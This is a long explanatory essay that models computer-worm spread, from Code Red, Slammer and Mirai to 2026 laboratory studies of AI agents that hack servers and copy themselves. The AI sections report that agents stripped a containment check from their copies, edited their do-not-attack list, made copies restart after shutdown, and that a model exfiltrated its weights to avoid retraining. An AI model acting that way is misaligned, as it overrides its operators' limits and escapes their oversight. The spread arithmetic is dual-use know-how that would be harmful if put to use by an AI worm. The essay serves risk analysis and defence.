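On 18 June 2001 a security company published a description of a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft released a patch eight days later. In mid-July a worm called Code Red began to exploit the flaw. Each copy ran 99 tasks in parallel, and each task picked internet addresses at random and tried to break into any machine that answered.

The first version of Code Red hardly spread. Every copy started its random number generator from the same values, so they all worked through the same lists of addresses and mostly reached machines that were already infected or immune. A version without this mistake appeared on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 machines infected in under 14 hours by watching a large block of unused addresses, which nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. At its peak the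 worm infected about 2,000 machines a minute.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted this equation to the outbreak:

da/dt = r · a(1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and r is the number of machines each copy infects per hour while almost all the others are still clean. (Staniford and colleagues call this rate K, which in ecology stands for the ceiling.) This is the logistic equation, with the number of vulnerable machines as the ceiling. Growth slows because copies pick their targets at random, so more and more of their attempts hit machines that are already infected. The equation assumes that all copies are equally fast and that nobody repairs any machines.

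The Chemical Abstracts Service logged how many times infected machines probed its network each hour. A growth rate (r) of 1.8 per hour fit that log best, and Moore and colleagues used 1.6 for their own counts. At 1.8, the number of infected machines doubles every 23 minutes at first, and the infected share rises from 1% to 99% in about five hours.

For a worm that searches at random, the growth rate r and the ceiling both depend on the number of vulnerable machines. If owners patch half of these machines before an outbreak, each copy takes twice as long to find a target, so both r and the ceiling fall by half. Patching in advance therefore slows an outbreak from the start, which a lower ceiling alone would not do.

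### The stop date and the slow repair

Code Red's author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight UTC on 19 July and attack the White House website instead. Growth was already slowing, but Moore and colleagues think the worm would have infected more machines if it had kept spreading. It survived on a few computers with wrong clocks until 1 August, when its programmed schedule allowed it to spread again. It infected about 275,000 machines that day.

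Between the two outbreaks, owners had 12 days to apply a patch that had existed since June. Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the previously infected machines every day from 24 July. Despite heavy news coverage, the patched share rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day and stood at 32% when the worm returned. The share then rose to 64%. By 14 August, owners had patched 66% of the infected machines in Britain but only 13% of those in China.

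Many owners probably did not know that the flaw affected their computers. In each time zone, active infections rose at about eight in the morning and fell in the evening, which suggests that many infected machines were office computers running a web server without their users' knowledge.

Staniford and colleagues estimated that slightly under 40% of the vulnerable machines remained unrepaired on 1 August, because the growth constant that day was only about 0.7. The survey of actual machines, which is more direct evidence, implies 68%. Filters or congestion may also have slowed the August outbreak.

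Patching an infected machine, or cleaning it in a way that lasts, raises the removal rate, m in the formula R = b/m. When each copy infects 1.8 others per hour, R stays below 1 only if people remove copies within 33 minutes of infection on average. If people removed a steady 1.5% of copies a day, a copy would last more than two months on average.

Moore and colleagues also found that infected machines are easy to overcount. Between 2 and 16 August they saw two million internet addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than 143,000 in the same ten minutes. Internet providers often give a home computer a new address when it reconnects, so one infected machine can appear as many.

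### Patching and congestion during the outbreak

The number of Code Red probes fell during the last hours of 19 July, whereas a logistic curve rises and then flattens. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) explains the fall with a "two-factor" model. People repaired machines while the worm was spreading, and the worm's traffic overloaded some routers, which slowed its search for targets.

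Let M be the number of machines that were vulnerable at the start, S the number that are still vulnerable, I the number that are spreading the worm, and J the number that it has ever infected. The model is then:

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dS/dt = −βSI − μSJ

β = β₀(1 − I/M)^η

In the first equation, the worm infects new machines at a rate set by β, and people clean infected ones at the rate γ. In the second, vulnerable machines leave the pool when the worm infects them or their owners patch them first. Patching speeds up as J grows and more people hear of the outbreak. The third equation represents congestion. Zou and colleagues set η to 3, so the infection rate falls to an eighth of its initial value when half of the machines are spreading the worm.

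The number of spreading machines rises only while βS is greater than γ, so the reproduction number at any moment is βS/γ. With the values Zou and colleagues used, it starts at 16. It falls as vulnerable machines become scarce and the network slows down, and the outbreak peaks when the reproduction number reaches 1.

On this model, Code Red had infected about 60% of vulnerable servers by 19:00 UTC, whereas Staniford and colleagues thought it had reached nearly all of them. If Zou and colleagues are right, repair and congestion caused much of the worm's slowdown, rather than a shortage of machines left to infect.

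The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. Zou and colleagues chose the model's constants to match the observed curve, so a good match was likely. The curve also cannot show how much of the slowdown came from repair and how much from congestion. They also note that more than 150,000 of the 350,000 infected machines had stopped scanning before midnight. But Moore and colleagues found that most machines stopped in the final hour, so some of the early ones may have had fast clocks.

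### Slammer: a shortage that came too late

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes and needed no reply, so each infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Early on, each machine sent an average of about 4,000 copies per second. A machine infected with Code Red managed about 11 attempts per second, because it had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply.

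*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that each copy of Slammer initially infected about seven machines per minute, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The paper gives doubling times of 8.5 seconds for Slammer and 37 minutes for Code Red, but these seem to be the average times one copy took to infect one other machine. Because new copies start spreading at once, the logistic equation gives shorter doubling times of about 6 seconds and 26 minutes.

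After about three minutes, copies of Slammer were competing with each other for bandwidth. The 75,000 or more infected machines would together have sent 300 million packets per second at the early rate, but the total peaked at about 55 million because the shortage cut each copy's output by roughly four fifths. This delayed the worm by minutes but did not lower the number of machines it could infect, because the copies still scanned most of the internet in about ten minutes.

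The shortage of bandwidth that slowed the Slammer worm also caused most of the damage, because the machines' owners needed the same bandwidth. Slammer carried no code to damage anything, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and the loss of data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Most of the disruption came from infected machines that saturated their own site's connection or crashed its network equipment.

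Many network operators blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour. That relieved the congestion, but the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Blocking was unusually easy because few important services used the same channel. If Slammer had stopped sending after ten minutes, the operators might never have identified many of the infected machines.

### Worms that overloaded, destroyed or repaired their hosts

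The Morris worm, which graduate student Robert Morris released on the evening of 2 November 1988, hindered itself by overloading the machines it infected. A new copy usually checked whether another was already running on the same machine, and if so, one of the two would quit. About one copy in seven kept running anyway, probably so that administrators could not keep the worm out by faking an existing infection. Copies accumulated on the same machines until the machines slowed to a halt.

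Reinfection slowed the worm's spread, because overloaded machines were less able to attack others, and it also alerted people to the worm. A warning appeared at 00:34 the next morning, six and a half hours after the release. Administrators disconnected their machines, and programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and circulated fixes. By then it had infected about 10% of the computers on the internet, according to a 2002 talk by Staniford and colleagues.

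The Witty worm of March 2004 destroyed the machines it ran on. It attacked firewall products from Internet Security Systems, so its victims were people who had taken steps to protect their computers. An infected machine sent out 20,000 packets, overwrote a random part of its own hard disk, and repeated the cycle until it crashed. On a typical home connection of the time, one cycle took about 5 to 30 minutes.

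Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, found that the outbreak peaked after about 45 minutes, at no more than 12,000 machines. Half of these were inactive within 12 hours, mainly because the worm had wrecked them. This destruction ended the infection, consistent with the dependence argument that a worm that destroys its hosts should limit itself. But it protected few machines, because Witty reached new hosts within minutes and took hours to destroy them.

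Witty also avoided the slow start that makes small populations vulnerable. It infected 110 machines in the first ten seconds, far too many for a random search, so its author must have prepared a list of targets or already controlled some machines. The recorded total of infected machines may be too low. Mikko (2004) argued in *Witty once more*, a post on the security company F-Secure's blog, that the worm corrupted many machines before monitors could detect them and that firewalls hid others.

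Of these worms, Welchia most resembles a predator. Its target, Blaster, started spreading on 11 August 2003 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched 26 days earlier. A week later someone released Welchia, which entered machines through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer.

Welchia could infect any machine with the flaw, whether or not Blaster was there, so it did not depend on Blaster as a predator depends on its prey. Each patch it installed left fewer machines for both worms. Its search for targets produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including Air Canada's check-in system. Welchia's author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004, and Blaster outlasted it on machines that nobody had patched. Defenders could not have relied on such a worm to control Blaster, since it existed only because one person chose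 to write it, and it did damage of its own.

Worms can also suppress each other by accident. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw as Code Red, suppressed Code Red for a while in August 2001. Code Red II shut itself down on 1 October as programmed, while Code Red continued to return every month. The botnets that now compete for household devices are designed to suppress each other.

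### When an infection can persist

The viruses of the early 1990s spread mostly on floppy disks, much more slowly than these worms. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) describes six years of records from several hundred thousand office computers. Thousands of viruses existed, but fewer than 10% turned up in a real incident, and even the most common infected only a small share of machines.

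Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White at IBM had explained this from 1991 onwards with a model in which a cleaned machine can catch the virus again:

di/dt = b · i(1 − i) − m · i

Here i is the infected share, b is the rate of addition and m is the rate of removal, as in the formula R = b/m. The virus can persist only if R is above 1, and the infected share then levels off at 1 − 1/R. In a simulation of 100 machines with b five times as large as m, the infected share rose to a plateau, which is 80% according to the equation. When b was 10% smaller than m, the virus soon disappeared.

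*Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes the failure of most viruses partly to this threshold. The model explains less well the viruses that persisted at very low levels. To level off at one machine in a thousand, a virus would need an R of 1.001, and it would be a strange coincidence if many viruses were so close to the threshold. The paper suggests that people exchanged software with only a few others, which slowed the spread, and that well-run companies checked neighbouring machines whenever they found an infected one.

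The physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, offered another explanation. Kephart and White's equation treats all machines as equally connected, but in many real networks a few members have an enormous number of links. Let λ be the rate at which an infection crosses a single link, divided by the rate at which people clean machines. The infection can persist if λ is above:

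λc = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

Here k is the number of links a machine has, ⟨k⟩ is its average, and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square. Squaring gives the best-connected machines much more weight. If 990 machines have 4 links each and 10 have 400 each, the average is about 8 and the threshold is about 0.005. If the same links were spread evenly, the threshold would be about 0.126, or about 25 times as high. A hub catches the infection easily and passes it to many other machines, some of which reinfect the hub after somebody cleans it.

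In a "scale-free" network, the number of machines with k links falls off only as a power of k, such as 1/k³. If such a network were infinitely large, ⟨k²⟩, the average of k², would be infinite and the threshold would be zero. An infection could then persist however slowly it spread, though it could still infect only a tiny share of machines. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated a version with an average of six links per machine. Their formula gives an infected share of about 7% when the spreading rate λ is 0.1 and 0.25% when λ is 0.05. In an evenly connected network with the same average number of links, the threshold would be 0.167 and both infections would die out.

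This fits the records of viruses that stayed rare but did not disappear. In data from the magazine *Virus Bulletin* on 814 viruses between 1996 and 2000, two of the three main types had typical lifetimes of about 14 months, although antivirus software that could remove a new virus was usually available within days or weeks. The viruses persisted because people were slow to use the software.

Real networks are finite, so the best-connected machine has a limited number of links and the threshold is not exactly zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated the threshold for such networks in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*. If the number of machines with k links falls as 1/k^2.5, which is a realistic degree of unevenness, the threshold in a network of 10,000 machines is close to a tenth of that in an evenly connected one. The threshold falls by another factor of ten each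 time the network becomes a thousand times larger. According to a later review, *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), models that assume even mixing can overestimate the threshold by a factor of ten or more.

These results apply to programs that move along existing connections, such as the Love Bug, which mailed itself to everyone in a victim's address book. They matter little for Code Red or Slammer, which could contact any address directly. Like the Love Bug, an AI agent that spread through stolen passwords or contact lists would depend on who is connected to whom. Defenders who estimated its chances from the average account could wrongly conclude that it was below the threshold.

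### A ceiling made of one flaw

In four of these outbreaks, the worm had infected most of its victims within a day:

| Worm | Fix available before the outbreak | Machines infected | Time to infect most of them | What ended the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | None | About 10% of the internet | Overnight | Disconnection and repair by people |
| Code Red, July 2001 | For 23 days | 359,000 | Under 14 hours | Built-in stop date, with vulnerable machines already running short |
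| Slammer, 2003 | For six months | At least 75,000 | Ten minutes | No vulnerable machines left, then filters and repair |
| Witty, 2004 | For one day | About 12,000 | 45 minutes | No vulnerable machines left, then destruction of the hosts |

People affected outbreaks most by patching computers beforehand and cleaning infected ones long afterwards. They had hardly any effect during the fast outbreaks. Automatic defences can act sooner, and Staniford and colleagues had called for them before Slammer appeared.

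The worms' ceilings were low compared with the number of computers on the internet, which supports the ceiling argument up to a point. However, Staniford and colleagues thought that whoever controlled a million machines could do enormous damage, and Code Red reached about a third of that number. Recovery from Code Red and Code Red II cost an estimated $2.6 billion. Slammer infected far fewer machines and was not designed to cause harm, but it still disrupted an emergency call centre.

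The number of reachable machines with one particular flaw limited how far a worm could spread, so the limit depended on the method of attack as much as on the internet. Code Red could not infect even all the reachable machines with the flaw it exploited. Its attack relied on a memory address that was correct for Windows 2000 but wrong for Windows NT, so vulnerable servers running NT crashed instead of becoming infected. The worm could not detect the crashes or try another address.

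A fixed method of spreading can also stop working without any defensive effort. The Brain virus of 1987 spread when people started their computers from floppy disks. It became rare as manufacturers switched to machines that started from a hard disk, which the virus could not infect. White and colleagues concluded that changes in computers and operating systems did more than antivirus software to determine which viruses were common worldwide.

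Programmers have already raised the limit on how far a worm can spread by giving it more ways to spread. The Nimda worm of September 2001 had at least five, including e-mail, shared folders, infected web pages and the back doors that Code Red II had left open. E-mail took it past many firewalls that blocked other worms, and it survived on the internet for months. Staniford and colleagues also described worms that would accept signed updates from their author, so they could receive a new method of attack after the old one had stopped working.

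An AI agent that could find new flaws would not need to wait for its author to supply them. As one group of vulnerable machines ran out, it could start on another, and the outbreak would follow a series of logistic curves instead of one. If the agent searched at random, each additional flaw would also speed up growth, because more of the addresses it tried would be vulnerable.

Unlike the worms, an AI agent that carries its own weights would also be limited by the number of machines large enough to hold them. Slammer's 376 bytes could run on any machine they entered, but many machines that an agent could break into would be too small. This second limit depends on hardware and on the size of capable models, which patches do not affect.

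## Laboratory AI worms: copying across test networks

In 2026 two research groups built AI agents that break into other computers and start working copies of themselves there. Both groups used machines they had set up for the purpose, so their results cannot show how large a real outbreak would grow. But they did measure some quantities in the earlier equations, such as how often a copying attempt succeeds and how quickly the number of copies grows.

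### Fifteen outbreaks on 33 machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that a team led from the University of Toronto released 15 times on a simulated company network. The network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows computers and small devices such as a camera and a printer. The worm's decisions came from an open-weight 2025 model small enough to run on one data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Each trial began with a single agent and ran for seven days without human help.

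This worm searched each machine for a weakness and worked out how to use it, whereas older worms carried a fixed method of attack. Once it had full control of a machine, it installed its own program and started a new agent, which looked for more machines.

On average, the worm correctly identified the weakness of 31.3 of the 33 machines, took full control of 23.1 (70%) and started a copy on 20.4 (62%). The average trial reached about five generations of copies, and the longest lines reached seven. Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff* (2026) reports that the worm exploited nearly three quarters of the network. That matches the 73.8% in the paper, but the figure appears to be a share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had identified.

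Most copies did not run their own model. A camera is not powerful enough to run the worm's model, so a copy on a camera has to send its queries to a machine that can run it. Five of the 33 machines represented computers with a suitable processor, but the team had too few processors to equip them in every trial, so it tested separately whether the worm could set up a new machine running the model.

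In that test, the agent had administrator access to the five machines from the start. It got the model running and launched a copy in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Copies that relied on a model running elsewhere succeeded in 93.8% of attempts. In the main trials, the worm took control of these five machines in about 58% of attempts on average, so taking control of a machine and then launching a copy with its own model would succeed roughly 40% of the time.

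### Why growth was linear and then slowed

The Toronto worm's numbers rose in a roughly straight line and then began to level off, whereas a small population in the logistic equation grows almost exponentially. The worm reached half of the network in about five days, at a rate of about 3.3 machines a day, and then added perhaps two a day until the trial ended.

Guan and colleagues attribute the later slowdown to the network's size and the difficulty of taking over the remaining machines. The worm took over one web server in all 15 attempts, but took over two others only once each, in 54 and 49 attempts. A machine with a 2% chance of being taken over on each attempt takes 50 attempts on average, compared with two for a machine with a 50% chance. Code Red slowed down because its copies kept probing machines that were already infected. The Toronto copies mostly avoided this by reserving targets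 and telling each other which ones were left.

On the overall pace, Guan and colleagues note that each target required hundreds of requests to the model. They do not explain why the early growth was linear, but their set-up suggests a reason. All 15 trials shared 30 processors, which allowed each trial about ten requests at a time, whether it had two copies or twenty, so new copies added no computing power. Tierra's population grew linearly for the same reason, since all its programs shared one processor.

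If computing sets the pace, the number of copies N grows at the rate:

dN/dt = C/w

C is the number of requests the population can run at once, and w is the computing used per new copy, including failed attempts. With C fixed at 10 and 3.3 new copies a day, w is about 3 slot-days, the equivalent of one request slot running for three days. This assumes the copies kept all ten slots busy.

In a real outbreak, captured machines could add to C. Suppose a share g of them can run the model and each provides c more slots. Once this captured computing exceeds what the worm started with, growth becomes exponential at a rate of about:

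r = gc/w

In the test network, 5 in every 33 machines could run the model (g = 5/33), and one processor could handle three to six requests at once, depending on its type. If 68.8% of set-ups succeeded, the worm population would double every three to seven days. If only one machine in a hundred could run the model, doubling would take 50 to 100 days.

These figures are rough, and the evidence that shared computing caused the linear growth is circumstantial. Worms tend to infect the most vulnerable machines first, so a declining success rate could also have offset the growing number of copies. Repeating the trials with a larger pool of processors would help separate the two explanations. The pool also helped the worm at the start by supplying computing power it had not yet captured. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with only one suitable machine might spread more slowly.

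### Conditions that favoured the worm

The researchers gave every machine at least one weakness that the worm could in principle exploit. Every machine could connect to every other, whereas many companies divide their networks into sections. No machine ran antivirus or other defensive software, and nobody tried to remove the worm during the main trials, so the removal rate m in the formula R = b/m was close to zero.

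Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, called the worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept". He told Live Science, in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, that the study shows the approach is possible, but not that it would work reliably even in a minimally defended company. The worm scanned the network and repeated failed attacks, which basic monitoring might notice.

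The team also limited the worm by giving it no means of hiding and not letting it use stolen passwords to more capable commercial models. Its own model was small and often made coding mistakes, which caused most of its failed attacks. These handicaps make the trials a poor guide to the best an AI worm could do, but they do not make up for the lack of defenders.

One trial, which Guan and colleagues left out of their main results, gives some idea of what happens when people do remove copies. The team had mistakenly packed a file of administrator passwords with the worm, and the copies shared the passwords and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut down all the copies except one, which they had overlooked. That copy still had the passwords and started a second wave.

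A single cull reduces N but leaves b and m unchanged, so the survivors can multiply as fast as before. One copy becomes 32 after five doublings. To end the outbreak, the researchers would have had to find every copy or change the passwords.

### A worm that edited its own program

Nobody told the worm to improve its own code, but it sometimes changed the code when a rule or a fault blocked it. The researchers had given it a list of machines to leave alone, and agents sometimes found this list and removed their intended target from it.

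The agent's program contained a check meant to stop it from running outside the laboratory, but on some systems the check wrongly stopped new copies from starting. On several occasions the parent agent read the error message, found the check in the copy's program and deleted it, and the new copy then ran. In two other cases, an agent set a copy to restart automatically if anyone shut it down.

None of these agents escaped, because the barriers that contained them ran on the host system, outside the virtual machines they could control. The limits inside the worm's program were less reliable. Code Red stopped spreading on the date its author had set because it could not change its own schedule. An AI worm might find and remove such a date, and any copies made from the altered program would inherit the change.

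### Copying the whole model

The research organisation Palisade tested a more demanding form of copying, in which every new agent has a complete model on its own machine. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to take over a named server and install a model there, along with the program that lets it act. They counted an attempt as successful if the new model answered requests.

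The tests covered several versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, OpenAI's GPT and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The table gives success rates on the first target, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

| Family | Oldest version tested | Middle version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Opus 4 (May 2025): 6% | Opus 4.5 (November 2025): 16% | Opus 4.6 (February 2026): 81% |
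| GPT | GPT-5 (August 2025): 0% | GPT-5.1 (November 2025): 0% | GPT-5.4 (March 2026): 33% |
| Qwen, 35 billion numbers | Qwen3.5: 0% | None | Qwen3.6: 13% |

A smaller Qwen3.6 model, with 27 billion parameters, reached 33%, and a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion reached 19%. Between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, most of the improvement came after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs but got a model working in two. Opus 4.6 took full control in 35 of 36 and got a model working in 29.

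The Claude and GPT agents installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model rather than copies of themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their own models private. If Opus 4.6 started an outbreak this way, the next generation would have Qwen's success rate, which was 19% on the same target.

Air and colleagues also tested whether Qwen's copies could make copies. They saved a server on which the 122-billion-parameter model had installed itself, started many new runs from it against a second target, and then repeated the process with a third stage of targets. The success rate fell from 19% (9 of 47 runs) to 9% (10 of 114) and then 6% (6 of 94).

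This fall does not show that the copies deteriorated, because the targets differed at each stage and the gap between 9% and 6% could easily be chance. The model took full control in 64% of runs at the first stage, 94% at the second and 96% at the third, so the later copies were at least as successful at breaking in. They failed more often when moving or starting the model.

In a separate demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself from a server in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes and needed one instruction, given at the start. Air and colleagues had prepared all the servers, and each copy could find its next target under the same name. The result shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would continue outside a test network.

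### How many attempts a copy needs

If a copy makes n attempts in its lifetime and each succeeds with probability p, its reproduction number is:

R = np

The population can grow only if R is above 1, so n must be greater than 1/p. At a 19% success rate per attempt, a copy needs more than five attempts in its lifetime. At 9% it needs more than 11, and at 6% about 17.

Air and colleagues report that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If failed attempts take as long, 17 attempts would take 9 to 17 hours. They also cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days at a 6% success rate would have an R of about 14, if it did not run out of targets.

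That condition is hard to meet, because each target needs one or two expensive processors, enough disk space for the weights, and a weakness that the agent can find and use. Each server in the experiment had one easy weakness and no defences, and exposed login details that real applications rarely store in such places. Air and colleagues expect finding suitable servers to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. A copy may run long enough to make hundreds of attempts but find only two or three suitable machines, which at a 6% success rate gives an R below 0.2.

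Refusals can also lower R. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model refused in 327 of 421 runs at the third stage. If we count those runs as failures, the success rate is 1.4%, or about one copy per 70 attempts. Refusals would be a weak defence against a determined attacker, because they varied with the wording of the request and further training can remove them from an open-weight model.

### Do agents copy themselves unprompted?

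In both experiments, people told the agents to spread. There is little evidence on whether an agent would start without such an instruction. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even though its measure of the ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

Agents sometimes copy themselves when they have a reason to. In a 2024 experiment, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its own weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

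An ordinary task can be enough to lead AI agents to copy themselves. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) told agents to keep an online service available while an automatic process kept shutting down instances of it. The service was the agents themselves, and the instructions did not mention copying. Of 21 models and settings, 18 added at least one instance in some trials. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in every trial and went beyond three instances in 90% of them.

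Most agents were worse at escaping the shutdowns. To stay available, they had to create a separate deployment that the automatic process did not control. Only seven of the 21 models and settings ever did this, and the best succeeded in 70% of trials. The others often kept adding instances where the process would remove them.

This is weak evidence of a desire to survive. Adding instances is a normal way to keep a service running, and the agents could do it with a single command. But an assigned goal can evidently lead to copying that nobody requested. Once a person releases a worm, it can spread without such motives because each copy receives the original instructions.

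### Which limits held

Computing power limited both kinds of copy. The Toronto worm could spread to small devices, but those copies needed a model running elsewhere. Each Palisade copy ran its own model, so it needed a powerful server. Difficult targets also slowed the Toronto worm, and after a week of attempts it had usually failed to spread to several machines.

Both limits can loosen, since better models would need fewer attempts per machine and faster processors would shorten each attempt. Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, but the targets were easy, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform against well-defended ones.

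Dependence on one flaw was the limit that weakened most. Suppose 30 common flaws each affect 2% of a company's machines, independently of each other. A worm that can use only one flaw can infect 2% of the machines, while a worm that can use all 30 can infect 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If the company fixes one flaw everywhere, it may stop the first worm entirely, but it reduces the share of machines the second can infect by only about one percentage point.

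An AI worm can also learn to exploit more weaknesses during an outbreak. Three of the Toronto machines had flaws that became public only after the worm's model had finished training. Given published descriptions of the flaws, the worm took control of those machines in 41 of 67 attempts.

Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity, told Live Science that "you can't patch your way out of it". Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy, replied that patching promptly, strong passwords and extra login checks still protect against such worms. These claims are compatible, since fixing one flaw does little, but fixing most of them would greatly reduce how far a worm could spread. AI can also help fix flaws, as David Lie, a Toronto professor who commented on the manuscript, told Mogensen (2026) in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads*.

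Spreading between companies may be harder than spreading within one. The Toronto worm began inside the network, where common weaknesses were enough. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) argue that the main obstacle to a major destructive worm is the need for a rare kind of flaw that gives an attacker extensive control of widely used software without any action by its user. The cybersecurity experts and forecasters they surveyed broadly agreed, though each round had only 17 to 21 respondents. The median expert expected AI to help many moderately skilled hackers exploit such flaws by 2031, and the median forecaster by 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because AI's ability to do this improved dramatically in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

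Even a worm that depends on one such flaw can do great damage before it reaches its ceiling. WannaCry spread through a single Windows flaw in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. An accidental kill switch stopped it after seven hours. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it had caused about $1 billion of damage by then.

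## Household devices: rival botnets and small AI models

The laboratory worms needed a data-centre processor to run their models, and few machines that have one are easy to break into. Cameras, home routers and television boxes are far more numerous and much less secure. Owners rarely update them, and many still have their factory passwords. Criminals have competed for these devices for a decade, assembling them into botnets, which are groups of hijacked machines under common control. Most botnets flood websites with traffic until the sites fail. A self-copying AI agent that spread to these devices would therefore encounter existing botnets.

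### How Mirai spread

The botnet that made these devices notorious, Mirai, appeared on 1 August 2016. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, describe how it spread:

1. An infected device probes random internet addresses for Telnet, an old system for logging in to a machine remotely.
2. If a device answers, Mirai tries ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a list of 62 factory settings.
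3. When a pair works, Mirai sends the address and password to a server.
4. A separate program logs in, works out what kind of processor the device has and installs the matching version of Mirai.
5. The new copy hides itself, shuts down rival malware, and starts to probe other addresses while it waits for orders.

One computer had searched the internet for two hours shortly before the outbreak, and 834 devices began to spread Mirai within the first minute. Mirai's author therefore probably started with a list of targets, as Witty's did. Mirai had infected 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. Its numbers doubled every 75 minutes at first, but growth must have slowed, because at that pace Mirai would have gone from 11,000 devices to 64,500 in little more than three hours.

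By September the botnet had levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000 devices. It stayed there although restarting a device deletes Mirai, because the factory password still works afterwards. Antonakakis and colleagues monitored 4.7 million unused addresses and recorded 116 billion Mirai probes in about seven months, or one probe per address every 12 minutes. If each probe tries 10 of the 62 username and password pairs on Mirai's list, all equally likely, a restarted device that accepts one of them would be infected again after about six probes, or roughly an hour and a quarter. A device that restarted once a month would then be free of Mirai about 0.2% of the time.

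### More ways in, and a slow decline

Mirai's author published its code on 30 September 2016, and other people soon modified it. In late November one variant began exploiting a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage home routers remotely. The total number of infected devices rose to 600,000, about twice the earlier plateau. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers had lost service, quickly patched its routers, and the peak was brief.

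By the end of February 2017, about 100,000 infected devices remained. Three providers, Telefónica Colombia, Claro and the Vietnamese operator VNPT, accounted for 30% of the total decrease. Between 21 September and 28 February, Telefónica Colombia lost 98.5% of its infected devices and VNPT lost 90%. Antonakakis and colleagues infer that some operators took action, but they do not know what the operators did.

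The worst damage came before this decline. On 21 September 2016 Mirai hit the website of the journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. A month later it attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Dyn recorded about 107,000 attacking addresses, 71% of which were also spreading Mirai. The attacker was probably aiming at gaming services and hit Dyn's other customers by accident.

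### Do resident botnets keep newcomers out?

A botnet benefits from keeping rivals off its devices, since two programs that flood the same target from one cheap camera share its connection. Mirai closed the channel it had entered through, and later versions hunted for competitors more aggressively. *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, by Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, reports that another botnet, Hajime, targets many of the same devices, and that its members pass instructions to each other instead of relying on a central server. Radware's *The Rise of the Botnets* describes Hajime removing existing malware and closing ports behind it, for no known purpose. Researchers at the University of Maryland counted more than 95,000 active Hajime devices after it acquired two new methods of attack.

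Simple arithmetic shows when such a defence works. Let R₁ be the resident's reproduction number when every device is free. As with the office viruses of the 1990s, the resident levels off when only 1/R₁ of the devices are still free. A newcomer with a reproduction number of R₂ on free devices can use only that share, so its actual reproduction number is:

R = R₂/R₁

Residents can keep out a newcomer that would spread well in an empty habitat. If R₁ is 4 and R₂ is 3, for example, the newcomer's R in an occupied habitat is 0.75, so its population shrinks.

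The result assumes that both competitors need the same devices, enter them in the same way and cannot evict each other. Mirai's operators broke all of these assumptions. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. The original group was the largest in early October, but two others had overtaken it by mid-month. Between November and February the operators tried 48 new password lists, and the botnet as a whole began probing 11 more types of connection.

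New features did not guarantee success. One group that quickly added passwords ranked only 19th of the 33, while the group that attacked Dyn became the largest without any visible change to its program. The rivals also attacked each other's control servers. Competition probably kept any one group from holding every vulnerable device, but it did not protect Dyn, because a single group carried out that attack.

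### Aisuru, Kimwolf and the problem of recovery

Botnets have since grown much larger. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from floods of traffic, estimated that a botnet called Aisuru controlled between one and four million devices. One of its attacks reached 29.7 terabits per second, nearly 50 times the size of Mirai's attack on Krebs. A related botnet, Kimwolf, infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly off-brand Android television boxes and cheap routers, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026).

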